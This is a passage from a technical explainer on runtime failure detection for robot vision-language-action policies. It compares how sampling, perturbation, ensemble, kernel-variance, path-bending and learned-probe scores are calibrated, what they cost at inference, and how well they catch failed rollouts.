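In familiar conditions, the gap may matter less than these figures suggest, because a rollout that outlasts every known success is already suspicious and a simple timer would flag it. The gap matters more under a shift that slows the robot down, since some successful rollouts may then last into the part of the band that has no data. Such a shift also affects a constant threshold, because a longer success has more chances to exceed it.

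The paper avoids this problem with the cumulative sum described earlier. It takes the sum's highest value in each of 50 successful rollouts. For a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, it sets the alarm threshold at the 46th smallest of these peaks. Because each rollout contributes one number, rollouts of different lengths need no alignment or filling.

A cumulative sum picks up small, persistent rises in the score, so it also reacts to harmless shifts. Suppose the normal score is 1, the margin is 0.25 and the alarm level for the sum is 3. If a change of lighting raises every score to 1.5, the sum grows by 0.25 per call and sets off the alarm at the 13th call, even if the rollout is going well. An alarm with a constant level of 2 on each score would not go off.

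### Calibrating on the shifts an operator expects

Including successful rollouts from shifted conditions in the calibration set can make all three types of threshold more robust. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction (2025)* tested this idea with a warning system that limits missed warnings instead of false alarms. When no calibration rollouts started in the upper half of a room, the rate of missed warnings rose well above its 5% target as such starts became more common in the tests. When these starts made up 25% or 50% of the calibration data, the rate stayed near 5%, even if the tests had a different share of them.

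The same approach would reduce false alarms in the earlier example, where a shift added 0.2 to scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 25 familiar and 25 shifted successes in the calibration set, the alarm level rises from about 0.96 to 1.12, and the false-alarm rate in shifted conditions falls from 24% to 8%. It stays above 5% because the limit applies to the mixture and all the false alarms come from the shifted half. The higher level also misses any failure in familiar conditions that scores between 0.96 and 1.12. An engineer who can recognise the shift in advance, such as a known change of lighting, could avoid these misses by keeping a separate alarm level for each condition.

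## What does each signal cost at inference time?

The sampling score needs less computation per call than the perturbation score, because it can reuse the encoded observation. If the backbone takes time B and the action head takes time A, drawing K chunks from one policy takes

B + K × A

while running K variants of the policy (for PFD, the original and K − 1 perturbed copies) takes

K × (B + A)

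Black and colleagues describe information in π0.5 as flowing only from the backbone to the action head, so all draws can share one encoding. Each copy with a perturbed backbone has to compute its own encoding. The robot needs one ordinary run anyway, so the monitor adds (K − 1) × A for sampling and (K − 1) × (B + A) for perturbation.

Lee and Har acknowledge that the perturbed runs require extra computation at inference, but they report no latency for either score. Other groups' measurements of π0.5 allow an estimate of the latency.

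### The action head usually takes longer than the backbone

The action head can take longer to run than the much larger backbone because it runs ten times in a row for each chunk. The head has 300 million parameters, while the backbone's language model has 2 billion, according to *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). *FlowPAC* (Cheng, Zhang et al., 2026) measured 68 ms for π0.5's backbone and 236 ms for the ten steps of its head on an A100, a data-centre GPU. *SnapFlow* (Luan, Li et al., 2026) found a similar split on an A800, as did *CrossVLA* (2026) on an H20. *AdaVLA* (2026) found that the backbone takes a larger share of the time on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to mount on a robot.

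The first two columns of numbers below are measurements in milliseconds. The others follow from the formulas, with all runs done one after another:

| Hardware | Backbone | Head | Two samples | Two variants | Five samples | Five variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 68 | 236 | 540 | 608 | 1,249 | 1,520 |
| A800 | 60 | 214 | 488 | 548 | 1,130 | 1,370 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 387 | 558 | 1,502 | 1,889 | 3,175 | 4,722 |
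| A800, one-step head | 60 | 23 | 106 | 166 | 175 | 415 |

On the A100, five variants take only 22% longer than five samples, and two variants take less than half as long. The formula slightly overstates PFD's inference time because, in π0.5, PFD perturbs layers after the image encoder. All variants could therefore share the encoded images, and encoding takes 36.5 of the 68 ms. Two variants would then take about 571 ms.

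Running two variants takes less time than drawing five samples whenever B is less than 3A. B is far below that limit in the first three rows. In the last row, which uses a version of π0.5 that Luan and colleagues retrained to produce a chunk in one step, the two options take about the same time. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) found that the backbone accounts for 83% of a one-step π0 call on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, which makes B almost five times A and puts it above the limit.

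The ratio can also be high with ten steps. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), going from 10 to 50 steps made the head five times slower but the whole call only 2.15 times slower. Ten steps must therefore take about 29% of the call, which makes B about 2.5A. Part of the difference from the table may come from how efficiently the software runs many small steps, so an engineer should time both parts on the actual robot.

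*RoVer* (2025) generates many candidate actions and picks one, and its timings can be used to check the formulas. With a different policy, ten candidates took 414 ms when the policy encoded the observation separately for each one, and 93 ms when it encoded the observation once for all ten. Solving the two formulas gives about 36 ms for B and 6 ms for A. The paper also measured about 6 ms per candidate in much larger batches, where the single encoding adds little to the time per candidate. For that policy, five samples would take 64 ms and two variants 83 ms.

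### Two runs are nearly as good as five

Lee and Har tested how the number of runs affects AUROC. The revision's figures are averages over the twelve shifted suites, while the first version's come from LIBERO-10 without added shifts:

| K | Sampling, revision | PFD, revision | Sampling, first version | Activation noise, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.806 | 0.852 | 0.831 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.875 |
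| 4 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.823 | 0.876 |
| 5 | 0.814 | 0.866 | 0.817 | 0.871 |

At K = 2, PFD's AUROC is 0.046 higher than sampling's. PFD takes 6% to 13% longer on the A100, depending on whether the variants share the encoded images, and up to 26% longer on the Jetson. Two PFD variants also score 0.038 higher than five samples and take half as long on the A100. That comparison favors PFD, because sampling also gains almost nothing from the last three draws, and an engineer short of computing time would draw only two.

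The first version supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. The policy succeeded in 94% of attempts, which leaves about 30 failures in 500 rollouts, and the values in the sampling column rise and fall by more than 0.01 with no pattern. K also seems to count only perturbed runs in that version, so K = 2 means three runs if the robot carries out the unperturbed policy's action.

Choosing two variants based on these results assumes that the head is slow enough relative to the backbone, as it is in ten-step π0.5, and that σ suits the robot. The tests of K also cover only AUROC, and Lee and Har report balanced accuracy only for K = 5. With a single perturbed copy, the PFD score for a call depends on one squared difference per action value, so it may fluctuate more, and an alarm threshold set on familiar tasks could transfer less well than with five variants.

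Entropy scores may need more samples than variance does. The FIPER tests used 30 to 256 samples per call, and *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* used 32 for ACE and STAC. Drawing 32 samples one after another on the A100 would take 7.6 seconds. With five samples, ACE takes no longer than variance, since counting samples in cells takes almost no time, and it had the higher average AUROC in simulation. Lee and Har did not vary the number of samples for ACE, so we don't know how much it would improve on the shifted suites with more samples.

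A regression policy such as OpenVLA-OFT has no sampling score that needs less compute than PFD. PFD perturbs the policy's image encoders, so the variants can share almost no computation and each needs a complete run. With a single perturbed copy, PFD reached an AUROC of 0.958 on unshifted LIBERO-10, so useful monitoring may only double the compute.

### Running the variants in parallel

A GPU can process several inputs at once as a batch, which often takes less time than running them in sequence. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), which generates many action chunks and picks the best, measured this for two policies, in milliseconds:

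| Batch size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56 | 84 | 138 | 243 | 445 | 865 |
| π0, in a slower implementation | 344 | 346 | 374 | 411 | 523 | 748 |

The batches can include different wordings of an instruction, each needing its own encoding, so the times are also a reasonable guide for perturbed variants. For π0.5, a batch of two takes 1.5 times as long as a single run, and a batch of five should take about 165 ms, or three times as long. For π0, a batch of four takes 9% longer than a single run. A slow single run probably leaves much of the GPU idle, so extra runs add little time, but software that already uses the GPU well has less spare capacity.

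Batching is simple for sampling and for activation noise, because every run uses the same weights. PFD's variants have different weights, but the low-rank form helps here. For variant k with activations h, the perturbed layer computes

W h + (σ / √d_in) × Aₖ (Bₖᵀ h)

where Aₖ and Bₖ are that variant's random matrices. The GPU can multiply by the large matrix W for the whole batch at once, then add each variant's small correction. With 64 columns, the correction takes about 3.5% as many multiplications as W itself. A full random matrix for each variant would require a separate large multiplication every time.

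The extra memory is also small. Each copy needs 1.2 million random numbers in each of 17 layers, or about 40 MB in 16-bit precision, so four copies take about 160 MB. Full random matrices for the same layers would take 4.6 GB. Each variant also stores its own encoding of the observation, which Cheng and colleagues measured at 17 MiB, so five take about 85 MiB.

### Does the score arrive in time?

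In LIBERO, a chunk of ten actions takes half a second to execute. On Lee and Har's real arm, a chunk of 16 actions takes about the same time if the arm moves at the camera's 30 Hz. Both robots finish each chunk before the next call, so the GPU is idle while the arm moves. The robot could start the original policy's chunk immediately and compute the rest of the score during that time.

On the A100, a second sample takes 236 ms and a second variant at most 304 ms, so either score is ready before the chunk ends. Four extra samples take 945 ms and four extra variants up to 1,216 ms, too long to finish in that time. A robot that waited for all five variants would need about 1.5 seconds per chunk instead of 0.8, so the whole task would take nearly twice as long. On the RTX 5090, running all five variants as one batch would fit easily. On the Jetson, an ordinary call already takes almost twice as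 long as the movement it produces, so even one more sample would slow the robot further.

A score computed while the arm is moving can't prevent the first actions of the chunk. If the score arrives after 304 ms, the arm has already carried out six of the chunk's ten actions. That is soon enough to stop a robot drifting off course, but not one about to knock over a glass. Preventing that would mean delaying the chunk until the score is ready. Robots that compute the next chunk while carrying out the current one have less idle processor time, so the monitor and the policy compete for it.

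The published results don't show any of this, because a simulator can pause until the computation finishes. The real-arm results don't show it either, because Lee and Har computed all scores afterwards from recorded inputs.

### Scoring fewer calls or fewer steps

Scoring every second call would halve the extra work. It should still catch many failures, because the rollout score depends on disagreement that lasts for several calls. However, a moving average over five scored calls would span about ten calls and respond more slowly. The engineer would also have to set the alarm level using scores from the same schedule, because successful rollouts are less likely to reach a high maximum when fewer calls are scored.

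A signal that takes little compute could instead be used to choose which calls get the more compute-heavy PFD score. One candidate is how much the path from noise to action bends, which can be measured from the ordinary run. But that signal stays low when the policy confidently does the wrong thing, so it would skip PFD in the cases where perturbation is supposed to help most. Triggers can also be slow. *CrossVLA* tried to skip policy calls by comparing new images with stored ones, but the comparison took 50 to 100 ms per action, or at least half a second per chunk of ten, while the policy call took only 280 ms.

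Another option is to run one perturbed copy per call, rotating through four. Each call would use the same amount of compute as K = 2, and the moving average would combine scores from all four. That might recover some of the small gain from K = 2 to K = 5.

A flow-matching head may allow a larger saving, though nobody seems to have tested it. At the first step the chunk is pure noise, which contains no information about the right action, so the best velocity the network can learn leads from the noise to the average of the demonstrated actions for the observation. An ideally trained head that covered the whole distance in one step would therefore return that average, whatever noise it started from. Luan and colleagues' measurements fit this. The average is the prediction that minimises mean squared error, and on held-out data the unmodified π0.5 had an error of 0.0089 with one step and 0.0124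 with ten. Luan and colleagues relate the increase to errors that build up over the steps, which may also contribute.

This one-step shortcut would make the sampling score useless, because all draws would be nearly identical. It could improve the perturbation score as well as speed it up, because the variance formula for epistemic uncertainty compares mean actions. The first of the original policy's ten steps already gives its mean, and running a perturbed copy for one step takes 81 ms on the A800 instead of 274 ms. However, averaging could hide important disagreement between copies. For example, one copy might mostly choose the left or right grip while another splits evenly among far left, middle and far right, yet their means could be equal.

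### Setting up the two scores

Both scores require an alarm level set from successful rollouts, and Lee and Har used 20 on their real arm. Choosing σ for PFD took another 30 rollouts on that arm, including ten failures. Lee and Har could test five values of σ on the same rollouts by rerunning the policy on the recorded inputs.

Collecting the failures takes the most time. If a policy failed as rarely as π0.5 does on LIBERO-10, ten failures would take about 220 attempts. Lee and Har end each attempt on the real arm after 35 calls, or roughly 19 seconds of movement, so 220 attempts would take at most 70 minutes of movement, plus the time to reset the scene after each one. A fleet of identical robots running one policy could share a single set of failures, but a laboratory that fine-tunes a new policy every week might have to collect a new set each time. The best σ that Lee and Har found for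 π0.5 on the real arm was far below the best one in simulation, so an old value may not suit a new policy.

Changing the number of runs, the flow steps or the scoring schedule changes the scores, so the engineer also needs a new alarm level. Finding it takes only computing time if the engineer has kept the inputs from the calibration rollouts.

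## Do ensembles, single-pass scores or combinations do better?

PFD's perturbed copies are a substitute for an ensemble, a set of policies trained separately on the same data, and take less compute. In the one direct comparison on a robot, a second trained policy detected failures only slightly better than a randomly perturbed copy. Other scores need neither a second policy nor extra samples, and one caught more failures on average than the sampling scores ACE and STAC in a benchmark of four policies. Nobody seems to have tested these alternatives against PFD on the same rollouts.

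### Separately trained policies

Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained policy several times, shuffling the data differently each time, because training several VLAs from scratch would take too much computing time. The resulting policies should agree where the demonstrations determine the action and may differ elsewhere. They can still share mistakes because they start from the same weights and learn from the same data.

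VFD, introduced earlier for two policies, estimates how different their action distributions are. In the entropy version of the textbook decomposition, epistemic uncertainty is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between each plausible policy's distribution and the pooled distribution of all of them. The pooled distribution is hard to evaluate, so VFD averages the divergence over pairs of policies, which gives an approximate upper bound. For M policies and N flow steps, the score is

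u = 1 / (M(M − 1)N) × Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₛ s/(1 − s) × ‖vᵢ(xₛ) − vⱼ(xₛ)‖²

Here xₛ is the partly finished chunk on policy i's path, and vᵢ and vⱼ are the two policies' velocities at that point.

A KL divergence can order situations very differently from the variance that PFD uses. Suppose two policies both know a left and a right grip 20 cm apart, but one chooses left 50% of the time and the other 60%. With shared starting noise, they choose different grips for about one noise draw in ten. In a second situation, each policy has only one grip, with a standard deviation of 3 mm, and the two grips are 1 cm apart:

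| Situation | Average variance between the two actions | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Same two grips, slightly different proportions | 10 cm² | 0.02 |
| One precise grip each, 1 cm apart | 0.25 cm² | 5.6 |

The variance is 40 times higher in the first situation, although both policies would probably succeed. The divergence is far higher in the second, where the policies differ by more than three times their own spread. In principle, VFD could therefore detect a small disagreement during a button press that PFD's variance would miss among larger movements. However, the exact equality holds only for ideally trained policies and very small flow steps, and Römer and colleagues did not test precision failures separately.

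VFD with two policies detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on PushT, 0.73 on three real-robot tasks and 0.79 on LIBERO-Plus, which changes things like the camera position, lighting and object layout. Its average of 0.72 was 8 percentage points above that of the next-best method, logpZO, which measures how unusual the policy's encoding of the observation is. ACE averaged 0.61.

VFD's lead over logpZO comes from fewer false alarms. It flagged 19% of successful rollouts, compared with 42% for logpZO. Combined with the balanced accuracies, these rates imply that VFD caught about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%. VFD's false alarm rate was still higher than its threshold was set to allow, since the 90th percentile of successful rollouts in familiar conditions would flag only about 10% of such rollouts.

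Römer and colleagues set the alarm level and computed the accuracy separately for each task, so a score could not do well just by separating hard tasks from easy ones, as it can with a pooled AUROC. Within a LIBERO-Plus task, though, a score could still gain from separating harder kinds of change from easier ones, since the policy's success rate ranged from 34% with a moved camera to 64% with a new object layout.

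### What does a second trained policy add?

The comparison of a second trained policy with a perturbed copy, mentioned earlier, was the last step in a series of tests in which Römer and colleagues reduced the cost of VFD on the real robot:

| Policies compared | Flow steps compared | Starting noises | Balanced accuracy | Added time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned policies | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
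| Two fine-tuned policies | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two fine-tuned policies | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms |
| Two fine-tuned policies | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One policy and a perturbed copy | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

Only the last two rows isolate the effect of training. Their accuracies differ by 0.02, which is less than the sampling error of either one, about 0.04 with 67 failures and 85 successes. The error of the difference is probably smaller because both rows use the same rollouts, but the result doesn't establish that a second trained policy is better at this setting.

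Four trained policies did clearly better than two, by 0.05, but the table has no row for several perturbed copies. Lee and Har's results suggest that adding perturbed copies may help less than adding trained policies, since going from one copy to four raised PFD's average AUROC by only 0.014. The two experiments use different statistics and policies, so running VFD with three perturbed copies would be a better test, and would need no further training.

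The last row also shows a way to use a perturbed copy with less compute. PFD runs each copy through all ten flow steps. The reduced form of VFD follows only the path of the policy that controls the robot, and that policy has already computed its velocities there. Each copy only has to encode the observation and predict one velocity at a point on that path. With the A100 timings for π0.5, this would take about 92 ms per copy instead of 304 ms. The point has to be partway along the path because the weight s/(1 − s) is zero at the first step.

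An ensemble also needs extra training time and memory. Keller and colleagues needed about four GPU-hours to train a second SmolVLA, plus 35 minutes each time they fine-tuned the policy on new demonstrations. SmolVLA has about half a billion parameters. For a larger policy like π0.5, a second 3-billion-parameter backbone would take about 6 GB of memory in 16-bit precision, while PFD's random matrices for four copies take about 160 MB.

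The extra training may link the score more closely to missing knowledge. Römer and colleagues used VFD to choose which demonstrations to collect. With 150 new demonstrations for three real-robot tasks, the average success rate reached 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative. If demonstrations chosen this way help more than others, the score must reflect something that more data can reduce. Nobody seems to have run this test with PFD.

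Keller and colleagues repeated the simulated version and got a smaller gain than the original. After 75 requests, success was 61.9% with VFD and 54.7% with random choice. Even this gain came partly from VFD collecting more new demonstrations. The procedure could request demonstrations that the policy already had, and random choice returned only 46 new ones on average, while VFD returned 69.

### Distance from the demonstrations

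Keller and colleagues ask whether the second policy is necessary at all. If policies disagree where demonstrations are scarce, an engineer could measure that scarcity directly. Their kernel-variance score does this with the encodings of a single policy. It compares the current encoding z with the encodings Z of observations from the training demonstrations:

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

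The kernel k measures the similarity between encodings, from 1 for identical ones towards 0 for distant ones. K contains the similarities among the training observations, and λ is a small constant. The formula is the remaining variance of a Gaussian process, a model whose estimates of an unknown function are more certain near its data points.

If n training encodings are identical and no others are nearby, the score at that point is λ/(n + λ). With λ = 0.001, one example lowers the score from 1 to about 0.001. At a point whose similarity to that example is 0.5, the score is 0.75. With λ = 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + n), which matches the earlier Bayesian calculation for the linear policy. Unlike PFD's random matrices, the score uses the training data and falls when relevant data is added.

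The score reflects how unfamiliar a scene is only in terms of the network's encoding, though. If the network encodes a familiar and an unfamiliar scene almost identically, the score is low for both. The score also doesn't reflect what the policy learned, so it would be low even if the policy performed a task badly after training on many demonstrations of it.

Keller and colleagues tested two versions on SmolVLA, one using the final encoding from the backbone and one using the action head's hidden state near the end of the flow. The second column below measures the benefit of handing the most uncertain starting situations to a stronger policy, where 0 is the result of random choice and 1 the best possible. The next two columns are AUROCs within a task, first for recognising changed starting observations, then for predicting failure on a mixture of changed and unchanged ones:

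| Score | Rank correlation with task success | Benefit of handing over | Changed start recognised | Failure predicted | GPU time for 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, backbone | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.8 min |
| Kernel variance, action head | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 8.9 min |
| VFD, two policies | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 38.8 min |
| ACE | 0.43 | 0.29 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

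The single-policy scores match the ensemble, and the backbone version is almost 50 times faster than the form of VFD used in this test, which took about 4.7 seconds per observation. The reduced form of VFD added 29 to 89 ms per call on the real robot. The hardware and software differ, so the times aren't directly comparable, but a robot that uses the reduced form would get a much smaller speedup from switching.

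The handover result is also weak evidence about individual attempts, because ranking situations only by how many demonstrations each task had gave a benefit of 0.52, slightly more than any of the learned scores.

One practical advantage of kernel variance over sampling and perturbation is that it can show which input is unfamiliar. Keller and colleagues scored each camera, the instruction, and the robot's joint and gripper readings separately. When they moved the target object by 10 cm, the wrist camera's score distinguished changed scenes from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.69 for VFD. When the robot reported its gripper position 3 cm away from the true one, the score for the joint and gripper readings detected every case, while VFD reached 0.62 and the overall backbone score stayed at chance.

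Separate scores can also miss a mismatch between inputs. If the instruction names objects from another task that are not in the scene, each input is familiar on its own, so all the separate scores do no better than chance. The action-head version, which uses the combined encoding, detected every such case.

These results don't show that kernel variance would work as a monitor during a rollout. Keller and colleagues changed inputs during execution and checked whether the score rose, but did not use it to predict the rollout's outcome. Some changes that the action-head version detected almost perfectly lowered success by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Like the distance-based score in Lee and Har's tests, kernel variance could therefore give higher scores to successful rollouts in unfamiliar scenes than to failed ones.

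### The bend in one path

A flow-matching policy's path from noise to action is nearly straight when the next action is clear. If the policy is certain of one action a, the ideal velocity at a partly finished chunk x and flow time s is (a − x)/(1 − s), which stays constant along the path. If several actions are possible, the predicted action can change as the chunk forms, which bends the path.

*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* calls its measure of this bending denoising acceleration. Over the first p flow steps, it is

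accel = p × Σ ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖ / Σ ‖vₜ‖

A straight path at constant speed has a score of 0. If the velocity keeps its length over ten steps but turns once, the score is 1.41 for a 90-degree turn and 0.17 for a 10-degree turn. Dividing by the velocities' lengths prevents long movements from scoring high merely because they are long. The calculation takes almost no time because it uses numbers from the ordinary run.

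The last flow steps make the score less reliable because dividing by 1 − s magnifies small numerical errors there. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the score's rank correlation with the spread of sampled actions was 0.54 over the whole path but 0.79 over the first five of ten steps. The failure tests leave out only the final step, so leaving out more of the late steps might improve failure detection, although a closer match to the sampled spread does not guarantee this.

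The paper compares the score with several other detectors on four flow-matching policies and two benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa. ACE and STAC used 32 samples per call, and all detectors used the cumulative-sum alarm described earlier, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The median rate on new successful rollouts was 9.7%, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The table shows the percentage of failures caught, including results for SAFE, a detector trained on labelled successes and failures:

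| Policy and benchmark | Denoising acceleration | ACE | STAC | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 85 | 85 | 90 | 80 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 87 | 64 | 77 | 65 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO | 53 | 68 | 62 | 70 |
| VLA-JEPA, LIBERO | 82 | 66 | 85 | 82 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 49 | 30 | 6 | 83 |
| SmolVLA, RoboCasa | 77 | 25 | 56 | 75 |
| GR00T N1.7, RoboCasa | 55 | 62 | 54 | 23 |
| VLA-JEPA, RoboCasa | 40 | 42 | 49 | 59 |
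| Reported average | 66 | 55 | 60 | 68 |

(The eight rounded values for SAFE average 67, slightly below the reported figure.)

Denoising acceleration catches more failures on average than either sampling score, STAC or ACE, but most of its lead comes from particular settings. STAC caught only 6% of π0.5's failures on RoboCasa because the robot carried out every predicted action, which left no overlap between consecutive plans for STAC to compare. Without that setting, denoising acceleration and STAC both average 68%. ACE fell behind mainly on SmolVLA. Averaged over the other three policies, it caught 59% of failures, compared with 61% for denoising acceleration.

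Even if the results were nearly equal, the bend would be preferable because 32 samples take far more computing time. But the benchmark doesn't include the plain variance of sampled actions or any perturbation score, so it can't be used to rank either of Lee and Har's two main scores. Like sampling, the bend misses confident wrong actions.

The method also doesn't work with every action head. A regression policy has no path from noise to action, and a head that produces the whole chunk in one step has no second velocity to compare with the first. PFD and kernel variance can still be computed for both kinds of policy.

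### Probes trained on failures

A learned probe is a small network that predicts failure from the policy's internal encodings or actions. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) uses the policy's hidden features from just before it computes an action. It trains on rollouts labelled as successes or failures, and the labels don't need to mark when a failure began. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores, while the other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

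The original tests trained the probe on some tasks and tested it on others, and compared it with the variance of ten sampled actions. These are the AUROCs on tasks that the probe had not seen:

| Policy and benchmark | Variance, movement only | Variance, gripper opening only | Variance, all numbers | SAFE, summed | SAFE, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.590 | 0.645 | 0.654 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
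| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.800 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.845 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.547 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.733 | 0.711 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.559 | 0.693 | 0.679 | 0.848 | 0.801 |
| Average | 0.624 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.780 | 0.770 |

π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates actions as tokens, and SimplerEnv simulates tasks from real-robot data sets. The probe is better on average, but sampled variance, which needs no training, did slightly better for π0 on LIBERO-10, the closest setting to Lee and Har's.

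The gripper's opening and closing also explains nearly all of the sampled variance's success in that setting. The variance of the gripper number alone had the same AUROC as the variance of all seven numbers, while movement alone was close to chance. The gripper's outsized influence on the variance, which looked like a flaw earlier, was useful here. ACE ignores the gripper's opening and closing, which may be one reason its results vary so much between policies.

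Like any sum over a rollout, the summed version of the probe may get some of its AUROC from the length of the attempt. The recurrent version does almost as well without summing its outputs, but it could also learn to count steps.

A probe can also work without access to the policy's internal encodings. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only two numbers from each policy call: the size of the predicted action chunk and how much it differs from the previous chunk where the two overlap. A small network combines these with the elapsed time and the instruction. On unseen tasks, its AUROC for the first quarter of the rollout averaged 9 percentage points higher than that of SAFE's summed version. For π0 on LIBERO-10, it was 0.714 compared with 0.589.

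The early AUROC may be less strict than it sounds. It uses the highest score in the first quarter of each rollout. If the quarter is measured by each rollout's own length, the window is longer for failures than for successes. A probe that returned only the elapsed time would then rank almost every failure above every success. Scoring the same number of calls in every rollout would remove this advantage.

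Changing the training data can also make probes warn earlier. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* trains only on the part of a failed rollout before the mistake, so the probe learns what precedes a failure instead of what follows it. On unseen tasks, this improved the paper's measure of early detection by up to 30% over the best previous probe. The probe adds less than a millisecond per call, but the method requires people to mark when each failure began. The paper's data set contains 3,180 annotated rollouts.

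Tuning PFD's perturbation strength requires some labelled failures, and needing them is usually the main argument against probes. In the benchmark of four policies, SAFE trained on 16 failures and 16 successes. With so little data, it caught between 23% and 83% of failures, depending on the setting. An engineer who has collected ten failures to tune PFD could train a simple probe on the same rollouts and compare the two methods on new rollouts.

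### Varying the network and the noise together

A nested design combines sampling, which changes the noise, with PFD, which changes the network. An engineer makes K variants of the policy, draws M action chunks from each with independent noise, and computes two quantities for each number in the chunk. W is the variance among one variant's samples, averaged over the K variants. B is the variance among the variants' mean actions.

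B is too large as an estimate of how much the network change moves the mean, because each mean comes from only M samples. Random sampling alone gives such a mean a variance of W/M. The corrected between-variant part is therefore

B − W/M

If B is 0.05, W is 0.08 and M is 4, the corrected value of B is 0.05 − 0.08/4 = 0.03. The 0.02 subtracted, two fifths of B, is the part due to the noise draws. The estimated total variance is 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11, so about 27% comes from changing the network.

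The corrected value can be negative by chance, as it would be with B at 0.015, which gives −0.005. Setting such values to zero before averaging over action numbers and calls would make the average too high, so it is better to average first. The estimate is also imprecise when K is small. If the means are normally distributed, the standard error of B with five variants is about 70% of its value for a single action number. PFD keeps the same matrices for the whole rollout, so this error persists. Drawing new perturbations at every call would let some of it average out.

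The noise must be independent between variants for this correction to be right. Suppose all the variants are identical and receive the same four noise chunks. Their means are then equal and B is zero, but the formula gives −0.02. Shared noise calls for a slightly different calculation, which also explains how Lee and Har's two scores are related. The variance has three parts:

- **Network (V):** changing the network moves the average action.
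- **Noise (N):** changing the noise moves the action in the same way for every variant.
- **Interaction (I):** changing the network alters which noise leads to which action.

Each score contains a different set of these parts:

| Score | Parts it contains | Value in the earlier two-setting example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | N + I | 4 |
| PFD, averaged over starting noise | V + I | 6.25 |
| Perturbed copies with new noise for each | V + N + I | 6.25 |
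| Corrected between-variant part | V | 2.25 |

The values come from the example in which one parameter setting leads to −2 or +2 cm and the other to +1 or +5 cm, with the noise reversed between them. In that example, N is zero and I is 4. Sampling and PFD both contain I, so a policy with several good options could raise both scores. If I makes up most of PFD in real policies, PFD and sampling largely measure the same thing. Giving every variant the same set of noise chunks would show how large each part is. With shared noise, the correction subtracts I/M, not W/M, from B.

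Such a test takes more time than either score alone. With the A100 timings, two variants with two samples each take about 1.1 seconds if run one after another, slightly less than five ordinary samples take. Five variants with four samples each take about 5.1 seconds. That is too slow for a monitor, but an engineer could run the test afterwards on recorded observations to find out which parts matter. With a one-step head, the five-variant test would take about 0.76 seconds.

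Liu and colleagues, whose noise injection appeared earlier, tried a simpler combination on language models. They add noise to a model's activations while also sampling its answers, so each answer comes from a different variant. They report that the spread of these answers detects wrong answers better than sampling alone. Because M = 1 in this design, it measures the total of all three parts and can't separate them, but a failure detector may not need to. PFD would become the equivalent score for robots, without extra computation, if each copy received its own starting noise.

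Nobody seems to have tried the full nested design on a robot policy. The closest existing score is the action distance that Römer and colleagues used as a baseline for VFD. It includes the ordinary spread of each policy's samples, which can hide the difference between policies. For example, if each policy's actions have a standard deviation of 2 cm, the average squared distance is 8 cm² when the means are equal and 8.25 cm² when they are 0.5 cm apart. The existing samples would be enough to compute a version that corrects for this spread and compare it with VFD.

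A combination can also join two separately computed scores, as FIPER's joint alarm does with action entropy and unfamiliar observations. In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, FIPER detected 55% of failures on average, the same as ACE alone, while its check for unfamiliar observations detected 40%. Adding the second score therefore did not raise the average detection rate in that benchmark. Combining sampling with PFD would help only if each score detected failures that the other missed. Lee and Har could check this by counting how many of their failed rollouts set off only one of the two alarms.
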